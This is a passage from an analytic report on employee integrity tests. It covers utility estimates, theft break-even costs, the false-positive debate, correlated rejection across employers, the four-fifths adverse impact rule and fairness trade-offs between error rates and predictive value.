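Supervisors often give very different values for the same percentile, and some would not distinguish an average employee from one at the 85th percentile. A simpler rule sets SDy at 40 percent of average salary as a low estimate and 70 percent as a high one, or $32,000 and $56,000 for a job that pays $80,000. A third method divides the salary among the tasks of the job and multiplies each share by the employee's rating on that task. According to personnelSelectionUtility, the 40 percent rule and the task method give similar answers, while supervisors' percentile estimates are about 1.8 times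 as high. Because SDy multiplies everything except the testing cost, the estimated gain before that cost is also about 1.8 times as high.

### Later corrections

The $376 million figure is relative to choosing people at random, which few employers do. If the firm in the first example already used a method with a validity of 0.20, the new test would add only 0.15, and the net gain would fall from $7.27 million to $3.07 million, or by 58 percent. (The software guide gives the fall as about 40 percent, but its own figures work out to 58.) According to the guide, the average fall was 59 percent in published estimates that Sturman re-examined in 2000.

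Boudreau pointed out in 1983 that the formula also leaves out ordinary business costs. Better workers use more materials and earn more in bonuses, the firm pays tax on the extra profit, and money received in three years is worth less than money today. The guide works through a case in which the 100 hires fall to 70 over four years, the firm keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of output, tax takes 25 percent and the discount rate is 8 percent. The gain over the older hiring method is then $579,000. Without these corrections, the gain over random hiring would be $8.2 million for the same hires over the same four years.

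A firm that uses a test year after year benefits from every new group of hires. Cabrera and Raju note that including these groups can raise the estimated gain above what earlier studies reported, even after tax and discounting. They also found very little research on how accurate any of the estimates are, and warned that it may be hard to take them very seriously without margins of error.

### How managers respond to the figures

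Latham and Whyte (1994), in *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, tested whether utility estimates persuade managers. They presented 143 experienced managers with a proposal to adopt a valid selection procedure. Managers who also saw a utility analysis showing large net benefits supported the proposal less than those who saw only the validity figures, or those figures with a table of the chances of success at different scores.

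*The Futility of Utility Analysis Revisited* (Whyte and Latham, 1997) reported a follow-up with 41 managers. An expert explained the analysis and answered questions, but support still fell. The expert, Cronshaw, later suggested that the managers had felt they were being sold something. *Is utility really futile?* (Carson, Henderson and Becker, 1998) reported two studies, with 145 and 186 participants, in which the original effect did not appear. Participants received the analysis somewhat better when it was explained more clearly. However, none of the repeat studies that Cabrera and Raju reviewed found strong support for the analysis among managers.

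These experiments measure persuasion, so they cannot show whether the $376 million figure was right. Managers may have good reason to distrust a return of nearly 100 times the cost of a test, because the later corrections remove much of it.

### Theft as a yes-or-no loss

Supervisors' percentile estimates do not work for theft. If 5 percent of employees are dishonest and staff are ranked by how much they steal, the employees at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles all steal nothing. The method therefore gives an SDy of zero, however much the dishonest 5 percent steal.

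The formula still works if SDy is calculated directly from the losses. Let *L* be the average extra loss from a dishonest hire, compared with an honest one, over the whole time he or she stays. With a base rate *b*, the standard deviation of the loss is *L* × √[*b* (1 − *b*)], or 0.218*L* when *b* is 5 percent. In the earlier example of 500 hires from 1,000 applicants, the test's validity of 0.20 corresponds to a correlation of 0.095 with a yes-or-no outcome. The gain before costs is then 500 × 0.095 × 0.218*L* × 0.80, or about 8*L*.

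This equals the loss from the roughly 8 dishonest hires that the Taylor–Russell model says the firm avoids. The agreement is no accident, since Cascio showed in 1980 that the Taylor–Russell model is a special case of the money formula for a yes-or-no outcome, according to *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*. For theft it is therefore simpler to skip SDy and write

gain = dishonest hires avoided × *L* − costs.

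Raju, Cabrera and Lezotte proposed a model of this form in 1996 for any job where supervisors see employees as either successful or not. It needs only the average value of each kind of employee and the change in the probability of success.

### The break-even loss

Suppose that each dishonest hire costs the firm $5,000. Avoiding 8.1 of them saves about $40,700. Suppose also that the test costs $15 per applicant, or $15,000 for 1,000 people. (All the prices in this example are invented.)

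There may be a recruiting cost as well. A firm that rejects half its applicants needs 1,000 of them to hire 500 people, which is 500 more than if it hired everyone who applied. If each extra applicant costs $40 to attract and process, the extra 500 cost $20,000. Total costs are then $35,000 and the firm gains $5,700. It breaks even when a dishonest hire costs $35,000 / 8.1, or about $4,300. A firm that already has 1,000 applicants pays only for the tests, so it breaks even at about $1,800.

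| Validity | Dishonest hires avoided | Break-even loss if the firm must recruit 500 more applicants | Break-even loss if it already has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.1 | $8,500 | $3,700 |
| 0.20 | 8.1 | $4,300 | $1,800 |
| 0.30 | 12.0 | $2,900 | $1,200 |

Plausible validities for detected theft range from 0.10 to 0.30, so uncertainty about the validity alone makes the break-even loss uncertain by a factor of three. Firms know even less about *L*. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes an industry estimate that American businesses lose $40 billion a year, but this figure covers 11 kinds of nonviolent crime, including vandalism and bribery, and does not include a loss per thief.

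Losses that average $5,000 can also be very unequal. Suppose nine dishonest employees in ten take $500 each and the tenth takes $45,500. The average is still $5,000, but 91 percent of the saving comes from avoiding the heavy thieves. If the test is no better at detecting heavy thieves than other thieves, the firm can expect 1.7 of them among 500 hires instead of 2.5. Because these numbers are so small, there is a 44 percent probability that 500 people hired with the test will include at least as many heavy thieves as 500 hired without it. A firm could therefore use a profitable test for years without being able to tell from its own losses that the test was profitable.

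### When to reject an applicant

Whether to reject a particular applicant is a separate question from whether the testing programme as a whole is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is dishonest, *H* the cost of hiring a dishonest applicant rather than rejecting them, and *R* the cost of rejecting an honest applicant rather than hiring them.

1. Hiring the applicant is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pH*.
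2. Rejecting the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*R*.
3. Rejection is the cheaper choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

If a bad hire and a wrongful rejection are equally costly, the threshold for rejecting an applicant is a 50 percent probability of dishonesty. If a bad hire costs nine times as much, the threshold is 10 percent. Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel used a threshold model in the dispute over false positives, and doctors use the same reasoning to decide whom to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends it to the choice of whether to test, since a test is useful only if some result could move a patient across the threshold.

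To set a cutoff, the employer should apply the rule to the applicant who scores exactly at the cutoff. When the test rejects half of the applicants, that person has a 4.7 percent chance of being dishonest, or odds of about 1 to 20. Rejecting that person is worthwhile only if a bad hire costs at least 20 times as much as a wrongful rejection. The employer should not use the average chance among everyone rejected, which is 6.6 percent, because it is raised by the lowest scorers, whom a lower cutoff would still reject. Using that average would understate the required cost ratio as 14.

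| Applicants rejected | Chance of dishonesty at the cutoff | Average chance among those rejected | Cost ratio needed at the cutoff | Cost ratio the average would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 12 | 10 |
| Lower half | 4.7% | 6.6% | 20 | 14 |
| All but the best 10% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 37 | 18 |

The difference matters for the firm that has to recruit extra applicants. At $5,000 per dishonest hire, the expected theft by an applicant at the cutoff is $233. To replace that applicant, the firm must find and test two more people on average, because only half pass, and this costs $110. The replacement has a 3.4 percent chance of being dishonest, which adds $169 in expected theft, so a rejection costs $279 in all. The firm should therefore hire the applicant at the cutoff. In terms of the rule, *R* is $279 and *H* is $5,000 − $279 = $4,721, so *H* is only about 17 times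 *R*.

Rejecting the lower half still pays overall, because the gain from turning away the lowest scorers exceeds the loss from turning away those near the middle. But if the firm rejected only about the lowest 35 percent, its net gain would rise from $5,700 to $8,700. It would need 769 applicants instead of 1,000, though it would avoid only 6.2 dishonest hires instead of 8.1. Rejecting applicants just below the 50 percent cutoff is worthwhile only if a dishonest hire costs at least about $8,550, twice the loss at which the programme as a whole breaks even.

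The threshold rule applies to a firm that can either hire an applicant or keep looking. A firm that already has 1,000 applicants for 500 posts must turn half of them away anyway, so it should take the 500 with the best scores.

### Costs that the employer does not pay

So far *R* has included only the firm's cost of a wrongful rejection. The honest applicant who fails also loses a job. If that means two more weeks without work at $600 a week, the applicant loses $1,200. Counting this loss would raise *R* from $279 to $1,479 and the threshold from 5.6 percent to 24 percent.

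With a test this weak, no applicant's chance of being dishonest reaches 24 percent. Even someone who scores three standard deviations below the average, as about one applicant in 740 does, has only a 14 percent chance. By this calculation, the firm should not reject anyone because of the test, so it has no reason to use the test. Rejecting the borderline applicant would make sense only if a dishonest hire cost about $97,000.

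An employer could object that somebody else gets the job, and that person's wages offset the rejected applicant's lost wages. In the example, about 233 honest people among the first 500 applicants fail the test and lose jobs they would otherwise have had. At $1,200 each, they lose $280,000, and nearly all of this goes to the people hired in their place. If the replacements needed the work just as much, the wages cancel out and the threshold returns to 5.6 percent.

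Rejected applicants' losses and their replacements' gains will not always cancel out exactly, and the employer's net gain is small by comparison. If just over 2 percent of the $280,000 loss is not offset, for example because rejected applicants spend longer unemployed than their replacements would have, it outweighs the employer's $5,700 gain. The losses and gains are also spread very differently when many employers use similar tests. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a reliable test would keep misclassifying the same people, who could be rejected repeatedly. Employers make mistakes with interviews and references too, but are less likely to make the same mistake about the same person each time. The Office also expected that, in theory, lower demand for people whom the tests label dishonest would reduce their wages and job opportunities.

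The saving from reduced theft may also be partly a loss transferred to other employers. The eight dishonest people the firm rejects still need work, and the Office thought that people with low scores might eventually find jobs where honesty matters less. Total theft falls if those jobs offer little to steal. But if a similar shop that does not test hires them instead, it bears the $40,700 loss that the first firm avoided.

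## Whether rejecting many honest applicants makes a test unacceptable

If a firm uses a test with a validity of 0.20 and hires the better-scoring half of 1,000 applicants, it turns away about 33 dishonest people and 467 honest ones. In the early 1990s, critics argued that errors on this scale made integrity tests unacceptable, no matter how much the tests saved employers. Defenders answered that most of those honest people would have been rejected under any method, because there were only 500 jobs.

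### The case against the tests

Dalton and Metzger (1993) argued in *"Integrity Testing" for Personnel Selection: An Unsparing Perspective* that integrity tests mark far too many honest people as potential thieves, even under the most charitable assumptions. They concluded that the tests were "largely without merit" for selecting staff.

The legal scholar George Hanson (1991), in *To Catch a Thief*, thought that those who sell and use the tests should have to prove the tests' worth, since any gain in efficiency harms the many people who are misclassified. He also repeated a complaint by Sackett and two colleagues that some publishers advertised the percentage of detected thieves who failed as a measure of accuracy, without saying how many other people failed. A publisher could have used the largest of the five theft studies to advertise 82 percent accuracy, although 58 percent of the staff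 with clean records also failed.

Every hiring method turns away some good people, but the Office of Technology Assessment gave several reasons for thinking that wrongly labelling an applicant dishonest does more harm than most such mistakes. A low score in arithmetic implies no judgment of the whole person, and may only steer someone towards work that needs little arithmetic. But a label of dishonesty counts against a person in any line of work, because no job calls for dishonesty.

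Failing an honesty test is also harder to recover from. People who fail a mathematics test can study and do better next time, but the true answer to "did you ever steal?" stays the same however much a person has changed. Someone who lied about an old theft on one test and then reformed could even score lower on the next by admitting it.

The Office was also concerned about the tests' authority. Publishers advertise scientific studies of their products, so an applicant who disputes a result has to argue against an apparently proven instrument instead of one interviewer's opinion. Finally, the Office raised the possibility, which nobody had tested, that honest people who are repeatedly denied jobs for supposed dishonesty might decide they have nothing more to lose by stealing.

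Publishers considered the stigma slight, because applicants usually don't learn their results and employers keep them confidential. That secrecy spares applicants some embarrassment, but it also prevents them from challenging a mistake. According to Hanson, publishers advised employers not to tell applicants exactly what the test was for, and to give it a harmless name such as "questionnaire".

### The publishers' reply

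Jones, Arnold and Harris attacked the Office's study in *Integrity Testing* (1991), an article in the magazine *Security Management*. At least two of the three had a commercial interest in integrity tests. Hanson identifies Jones as a vice president of London House, then the largest publisher of the tests, and the Office's list of reviewers gives Harris's affiliation as the Stanton Corporation, another large publisher.

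They said that the Office had underestimated the cost of employee theft, overlooked most of the research and failed to consult major users of the tests. They also said it had accurately concluded that no better alternative existed, but the Office had only attributed this view to one prominent psychologist, and it then quoted another expert who saw a central flaw in the validity studies. The Office itself concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor clearly dismissed the claim that the tests predict dishonesty.

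Jones and colleagues had a better point when they complained that the Office set higher standards for integrity tests than for other hiring tests. The Office did so for the reasons above. If a false label of dishonesty does more damage than a false label of poor arithmetic, an employer should want stronger evidence before acting on a label of dishonesty. But if the applicant never hears of the label and no other employer sees it, much of the extra damage disappears, along with much of the reason for a higher standard.

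The defenders also had support from outside the industry. An American Psychological Association task force of Lewis Goldberg and four colleagues reported on the tests in 1991. Ones and colleagues described its conclusion as generally favourable and its report as more thorough than the Office's, which they called "somewhat superficial". The psychologist David Lykken, a well-known critic of the polygraph, still had doubts. Ones, Schmidt and colleagues (1996) published their correspondence with him about the tests' validity in *Controversies over integrity testing*.

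Evidence of validity does not settle the argument over false positives. Dalton and Metzger rejected the tests even though they knew the Association had judged them usefully valid.

### Comparing the test with a lottery

Martin and Terris offered a more direct defence in 1991. (The Office's list of reviewers gives Terris's affiliation as the Association of Personnel Test Publishers.) They used the term "false-positive argument" for the view that an employer should not use a test if a person who fails it is more likely to be qualified than unqualified. In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"* (1994), they restated their view that this argument has merit in some situations but is generally out of place in hiring.

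The reason is clearest when the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose again that 1,000 people, 50 of them dishonest, apply for 500 jobs. The firm has to reject 500 people whether or not it uses the test.

| How the firm chooses | Dishonest people refused | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 25 | 475 |
| By a test with a validity of 0.20 | 33 | 467 |
| By a perfect test | 50 | 450 |

An employer using the test rejects eight fewer honest people than one using the lottery. Any valid test would reject fewer than the lottery, because the total is fixed at 500 and each additional dishonest person rejected leaves a job for an honest one. Even with a perfect test, the employer would reject 450 honest people, so only 17 of the 467 are rejected because of the test's errors, and the other 450 because there are too few jobs. An honest applicant's average risk of rejection falls slightly,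 from 50 percent to 49.1.

The result is very different if the firm has more jobs to fill. The next table assumes that the firm still rejects everyone who scores in the lower half, even if that leaves jobs empty.

| Jobs for the 1,000 applicants | Honest people refused by a lottery that fills every job | Honest people refused by the test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 467 | 8 fewer |
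| 700 | 285 | 467 | 182 more |
| 900 | 95 | 467 | 372 more |
| 1,000 | 0 | 467 | 467 more |

In the last row, the firm would have hired everyone without the test, so the test causes all 467 rejections of honest people. It also prevents 33 dishonest hires, or one for every 14 honest people rejected.

Ordinary hiring is probably closer to the first row. Hanson, a critic of the tests, wrote that employers often have many applicants for a limited number of positions. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted Sackett and his colleagues as saying that an organisation must be able to turn away a large proportion of applicants to use an integrity test at all. A shop that struggles to find staff is not in this position, and neither source gives the number of employers that are.

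Even when there are more applicants than jobs, the test must also not fail more people than the firm would have refused anyway. Suppose there are three applicants for every two jobs, so the firm must refuse 333 of 1,000 people. Refusing 333 at random would turn away 317 honest applicants, and refusing the 333 with the lowest test scores would turn away 309. But in some of the research that the Office reviewed, 60 percent of test-takers failed. A cutoff that strict would turn away 562 honest applicants and leave 267 jobs empty. Compared with refusing only the lowest third, it would keep out 13 more dishonest people and about 250 more honest ones.

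The firm can advertise again and fill the empty jobs, mostly with other honest people. The total number of honest people in work may not fall, but the 250 rejected honest applicants would have had jobs at this firm under a looser cutoff. The problem is worse when employers test existing staff, which Hanson's definition of an integrity test includes. These employees already have their jobs, so a shortage of places can't justify dismissing an honest one.

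The lottery comparison also counts only rejections. A lottery rejects 475 honest people without calling any of them dishonest, while the test rejects 467 and gives all of them a failing score for honesty. As the Office noted, a random procedure can reject people without classifying them. When the number of jobs is fixed, someone who cares mainly about who gets a job should therefore prefer the test, but someone more concerned about false accusations may still prefer the lottery, even though it rejects eight more honest people.

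### Whether anyone held the rule

Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel replied in 1993 that nobody held the position Martin and Terris had attacked, that a test is unusable whenever most of the people who fail it are qualified. In their reading, none of the articles that Martin and Terris cited said this. Readers could easily infer such a rule by mistake. Murphy, for instance, calculated how accurate a lie detector has to be before most of its positive results are right. This calculation rules out less accurate tests only if one also assumes that an employer must never act on a result that is probably wrong.

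Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel used a threshold model of the kind described earlier to argue that the right answer depends on how good or bad each outcome is. In that model, the supposed rule is correct only when hiring a dishonest person is exactly as bad as refusing an honest one. If a firm has jobs for everyone and must either hire or refuse all 500 low scorers, it should refuse them when one dishonest hire does more harm than 14 wrongful refusals. That might be true for vault guards, but it is much less likely for shelf stackers.

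They also objected that Martin and Terris took their examples from lie detection without considering how people use it. This matters for the lottery comparison because suspects in a police investigation do not compete for a fixed number of places, so clearing one does not require accusing another.

Martin and Terris replied in 1994 that all of these criticisms were inappropriate or incorrect, and that their critics had repeated the error the 1991 article identified. The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests, because a shortage of jobs affects the payoffs. If a firm has to reject somebody, rejecting one honest applicant usually gives the job to another, so the net loss is small, but if it has jobs for everyone, the rejected applicant loses a job that nobody else gains. The threshold model therefore gives Martin and Terris's answer when jobs are short, which is the situation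 they had in mind, and a different answer when there are enough jobs for everyone.

Whatever earlier critics meant, Dalton and Metzger came close to the disputed rule in 1993 when they rejected the tests because of the number of false positives. Their conclusion is hard to defend for a firm that has 500 jobs to fill and ranks applicants by score, unless being labelled dishonest counts as a serious harm in itself.

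To put numbers on the payoffs, the two sides would have needed to agree on the cost of theft, and they did not. Jones and colleagues thought the Office's estimate was too low. Hanson quoted Lykken, who wrote in a 1981 book that there was no persuasive evidence that Americans were any more a nation of thieves than in 1776.

### Failing at one employer after another

The comparison so far covers one employer, but an honest person who fails there can apply elsewhere. The outcome then depends on whether the second employer makes the same mistake. The Office's warning about repeated rejection applies to reliable tests, which give a person much the same score each time.

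Suppose that the 1,000 applicants in the example all apply to five employers, each of which refuses half of them. An honest applicant has a 49.1 percent chance of failing at any one of them. If the five employers use equally good methods whose errors are independent, the chance of failing at all five is

0.491⁵ ≈ 0.029, or about 3 percent.

If all five use the same test and scores never change, an applicant who fails once fails every time, so the chance is still 49 percent. Real tests probably lie between these extremes. The table adds two intermediate cases, which assume that scores follow a bell curve.

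| Correlation between an applicant's scores at any two employers | Chance that an honest applicant fails at all five | Number among 950 honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 16% | about 150 |
| 0.8 | 28% | about 270 |
| 1 | 49% | 467 |

In every row, the five employers together refuse honest applicants 2,335 times. If their errors are independent, 97 percent of honest applicants pass at least once. If they share a single test, all five refuse the same 467 honest applicants and none refuses the other 483. Comparing average error rates would not show this difference.

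Sharing a test also keeps out more dishonest people. When errors are independent, only about 6 of the 50 dishonest applicants fail everywhere, and the rest eventually find an employer who will take them. When employers share a test, 33 fail everywhere. A shared test therefore protects society more, but it also shuts many more honest people out of work altogether.

Repeated failures can also mislead an employer who hears about them, because a record of five refusals looks the same whether the errors are independent or the employers share a test. If the errors are independent, 19 percent of the people who fail at all five employers are dishonest, nearly four times the base rate. If the employers share a test, the figure is 7 percent, the same as after one failure, because the other four results add no information.

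Nobody knows exactly where integrity tests fall in the table. The psychologist Robert Guion told the Office that the lack of studies comparing different tests was a major deficiency in the research. But there are reasons to think the errors overlap a good deal. Hanson cites a press report that three publishers controlled 70 percent of the American market, so many applicants would have taken the same test more than once. According to Ones and colleagues, Sackett and his colleagues predicted that scores on different overt tests would be highly correlated because the tests are based on very similar ideas. Ones and colleagues themselves expected high correlations among personality-based tests.

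Shared records could have the same effect as shared tests, because if employers could look up old results, failing once might exclude a person for years. The Office found that some publishers kept computerised databases of results, searchable by an individual identifier, sometimes a social security number. They kept these mostly for research, and their own guidelines forbade giving results to a third party without the applicant's written permission. But nobody enforced the guidelines, and the Office did not know how far publishers and employers followed them.

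Creel and Hellman (2022) take up the same problem with hiring software in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They argue that an arbitrary decision by a single firm is usually not a moral wrong in itself, but becomes one when many firms rely on the same algorithm, because the algorithm's quirks can then exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities. On this view, a weak integrity test becomes a serious matter when most shops in a city use it.

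Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person?*, proposed measuring this by dividing the rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate that independent errors would produce. For honest applicants in the example, a shared test gives a ratio of about 17. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same individuals. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, and found that every available system misclassified some people's inputs. Improvements to one system mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. The two studies show that different products can share errors, but neither tested integrity questionnaires, so they don't show how often those tests do.

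### Refusing work for something a person has not done

Some critics would object to an integrity test even if every employer used a different one. The Office of Technology Assessment described a common principle that society punishes people for what they do, not for their dispositions. Even a person with a tendency to steal may resist it, and psychologists disagree about how much honesty depends on the situation rather than on a fixed trait. An employer who rejects someone because of a test score denies that person the chance to show self-control. The Office compared this with weakening the presumption of innocence.

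The usual reply is that refusing to hire someone is not a punishment, and that every hiring method relies on prediction. Employers have to choose before anyone has done the job, so they use references, school grades and interviews as signs of future conduct. If it were wrong to act on a sign that might mislead, employers could choose between applicants only by lottery. The presumption of innocence also protects people against penalties from the state and has never entitled anyone to a particular job.

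The reply works better for some test questions than for others. Someone who admits on an overt test to having stolen from a previous employer loses the job partly because of something he or she did. Frequent blushing is not wrongdoing, so an applicant who fails a personality-based test by reporting it is rejected only because people who gave similar answers misbehaved more often. Rejecting that applicant most clearly violates the principle about deeds and dispositions.

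How well the test predicts dishonesty also matters. In the example, 6.6 percent of the people who fail are dishonest, compared with 3.4 percent of those who pass. If a firm has to refuse half of its applicants and knows nothing else about them, that difference is a reasonable basis for ranking them. But it is very weak support for a label such as "not acceptable", which suggests something specific about the character of each of the 467 honest people who fail. The firm can rank its applicants and fill its 500 jobs without using that label or keeping a record of it.

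## Adverse impact: rejection rates across demographic groups

An integrity test may disproportionately reject people of one sex, race or age group. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one demographic group than for another. Since 1971, American law has allowed claims against employers for adverse impact they did not intend. Lawyers call this "disparate-impact" liability.

### The four-fifths rule

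The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the main American laws against discrimination at work. The EEOC (1978) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for detecting adverse impact. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally take a result below four-fifths, or 80 percent, as evidence of adverse impact.

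Suppose a shop hires 60 of the 100 women who apply and 45 of the 100 men. The men's hiring rate is 75 percent of the women's (45 / 60), which is evidence of adverse impact against men.

Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant. The second exception is important because small samples often break the four-fifths rule by chance. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations in which the groups did not differ, and the rule still often signalled adverse impact. For example, if 20 men and 20 women each have a 50 percent chance of passing, one group's pass rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46 percent of the time. With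 500 people in each group, this happens less than once in 1,000.

The rule applies first to the whole hiring process. If that process has no adverse impact, agencies do not usually examine its separate steps. But several steps that each satisfy the rule can break it together. If a group's pass rate is 87 percent of the highest group's at each of two unrelated steps, its overall pass rate is only 76 percent of the highest group's.

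### From a gap in scores to a ratio of pass rates

Two groups with different average scores will pass at different rates, but the ratio of those rates also depends on the cutoff. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If a share *p* of the higher-scoring group passes, then

pass rate of the lower-scoring group = Φ[Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*],

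where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Dividing the result by *p* gives the ratio that the four-fifths rule uses.

If half of the higher-scoring group passes, the cutoff is at that group's average, so Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0. With a gap of 0.2, the other group's pass rate is Φ(−0.2), or 42 percent, and the ratio is 0.84. The table gives the ratio for other gaps and cutoffs.

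| Gap in average scores | 90% of the higher-scoring group pass | 50% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The same test can satisfy the four-fifths rule at one cutoff and break it at another. The largest gap between the groups' average scores that satisfies the rule is 0.70 standard deviations when 90 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, 0.25 when 50 percent pass and 0.12 when 10 percent pass.

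A lenient cutoff satisfies the four-fifths rule more easily partly because the rule compares pass rates instead of failure rates. If two groups' average scores differ by 0.5 standard deviations and 90 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, 78 percent of the lower-scoring group pass. The ratio of 0.87 satisfies the rule, but 22 percent of the lower-scoring group fail, compared with 10 percent of the other. An employer who uses an integrity test only to remove the worst scorers could therefore reject one group at more than twice the rate of another without breaking the rule.

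### Group differences in integrity scores

The largest study of group differences, *Gender, age, and race differences on overt integrity tests* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 1998), compared average scores in four data sets covering 724,806 job applicants. Women scored higher than men, by about the same amount among applicants aged 40 or over as among younger ones. The two age groups differed very little. Ones and Viswesvaran described the differences between white applicants and black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian applicants as trivial.

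Gaps this small should rarely cause adverse impact by race. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, even a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would give the lower-scoring group a pass rate 92 percent as high. The difference between the sexes could matter more for an employer with a very strict cutoff. If men scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than women and only a tenth of women passed, the men's pass rate would be 69 percent of the women's.

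These were real applicants competing for jobs, whereas most research on group differences in personality scores has used people with nothing to gain from a good score. But the data very probably came from the test publishers, since few others hold so many applicant records, and publishers have an interest in showing that their tests treat groups alike. Publishers' studies of validity gave more favourable results than studies by others, so an independent check on group differences would be valuable too.

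Other evidence on race is mostly consistent with this. Reviews from 1985 and 1996 found that black and white test-takers usually had statistically indistinguishable pass rates and average scores. These results are for integrity tests, and employers cannot assume they hold for every test of character. In 2018, for example, the EEOC found it probable that the retailer Best Buy's use of personality tests had adversely affected applicants based on race.

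Cognitive ability tests produce much larger differences. In its advice on selection methods, the EEOC puts the traditional gap between white and black candidates at 1.0 standard deviation and between white and Hispanic candidates at 0.7, with virtually no difference between men and women. If half of white applicants pass, these gaps mean that black and Hispanic applicants pass at 0.32 and 0.48 times the white rate, far below four-fifths. The 1.0 figure is a broad summary, and the gap among applicants for a particular job is often smaller.

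### Adding an integrity test to a cognitive test

An employer who uses a cognitive test might hope to reduce its adverse impact by adding an integrity test. Suppose the cognitive test has a gap of 1.0 and the integrity test has none. The employer puts both on the same scale, adds the two scores and hires the applicants with the highest totals. It seems that the gap should fall by half, to 0.5, but it falls only to 0.71:

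1. The difference between the groups' average totals is still 1.0, because the integrity test adds nothing to it.
2. The scores on the two tests are nearly uncorrelated, so high scores on one are often offset by low scores on the other. The totals are therefore spread less widely than twice the spread of a single test. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41.
3. The gap in standard deviations is 1.0 / 1.41, or 0.71.

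If half of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio of pass rates rises from 0.32 for the cognitive test alone to 0.48 for the total. A gap of 0.5 would give a ratio of 0.62. To reduce the gap to 0.5 with equally weighted tests, the employer would need to combine the cognitive test with three others that had no gap and were uncorrelated with it and with each other.

The employer can also give the integrity test more weight. To satisfy the four-fifths rule when half of the higher-scoring group passes, it would have to weight integrity nearly four times as heavily as cognitive ability. The total score would then contain little information about ability, even though the employer used a cognitive test to get that information.

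The ratio improves even less if the firm uses the integrity test only to remove the lowest scorers and then selects on ability. Suppose the integrity test removes 10 percent of each group, and the firm still wants to hire half of the higher-scoring group. It must then pass 56 percent of that group's remaining applicants on the cognitive test instead of 50 percent. This looser cutoff raises the ratio from 0.32 to 0.35. The integrity test does not directly affect the ratio, because it removes the same share of both groups.

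### Equal pass rates and unequal errors

Pass rates do not show how often a test is wrong about each group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are dishonest, and a test flags 200 people in each group, so the pass rates are identical. If the test catches 80 of the dishonest people in the first group and only 40 in the second, it flags 120 honest people in the first group and 160 in the second. An employer could therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule even though honest people in one group are more likely to fail.

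An obvious remedy is to require equal accuracy for both groups, which can mean two things. Equal error rates mean that honest people in both groups are equally likely to fail, and dishonest people equally likely to pass. Equal predictive value means that applicants who fail are equally likely to be dishonest in both groups. If the base rate of dishonesty differs between the groups, a useful but imperfect test cannot achieve both.

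The reason follows from the earlier formula for the positive predictive value (PPV). With *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, the formula rearranges to

*f* = *s* × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

If two groups have the same *s* and PPV but different *b*, they must have different *f*. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relationship in the debate over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction. Its fairness conditions can all be met only when the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

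The next table shows the conflict for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. If the firm hired them all, it would later record misconduct by 100 people in group A and 50 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B, with A's error rates | Group B, with A's sensitivity and predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with recorded misconduct | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged, without recorded misconduct | 180 | 190 | 90 |
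| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 17% | 31% |
| Pass rate | 74% | 77% | 87% |

When the error rates are equal, a failing score is correct 31 percent of the time in group A and only 17 percent in group B. When the predictive values are equal, people with clean records are more than twice as likely to fail in group A as in group B. Both versions satisfy the four-fifths rule, with ratios of 0.96 and 0.85, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

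The last column would also require a test that is more accurate for group B. If the employer gave group B a more lenient cutoff on the same test, fewer of its honest members would fail, but more of its dishonest members would pass, so the test's sensitivity would also differ between the groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex.

Equal error rates matter more to an honest applicant, while equal predictive value matters more to a manager who has to act on a failing score. Psychologists usually check a test for bias by asking whether a given score predicts the same outcome in each group, which is closer to equal predictive value. A test can pass that check even if it fails honest people in one group more often than in another.

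### Recorded misconduct and unequal surveillance

The conflict arises from different base rates, but employers observe only recorded misconduct. If a firm watches one group more closely, it will record more misconduct by that group even when both groups behave alike.

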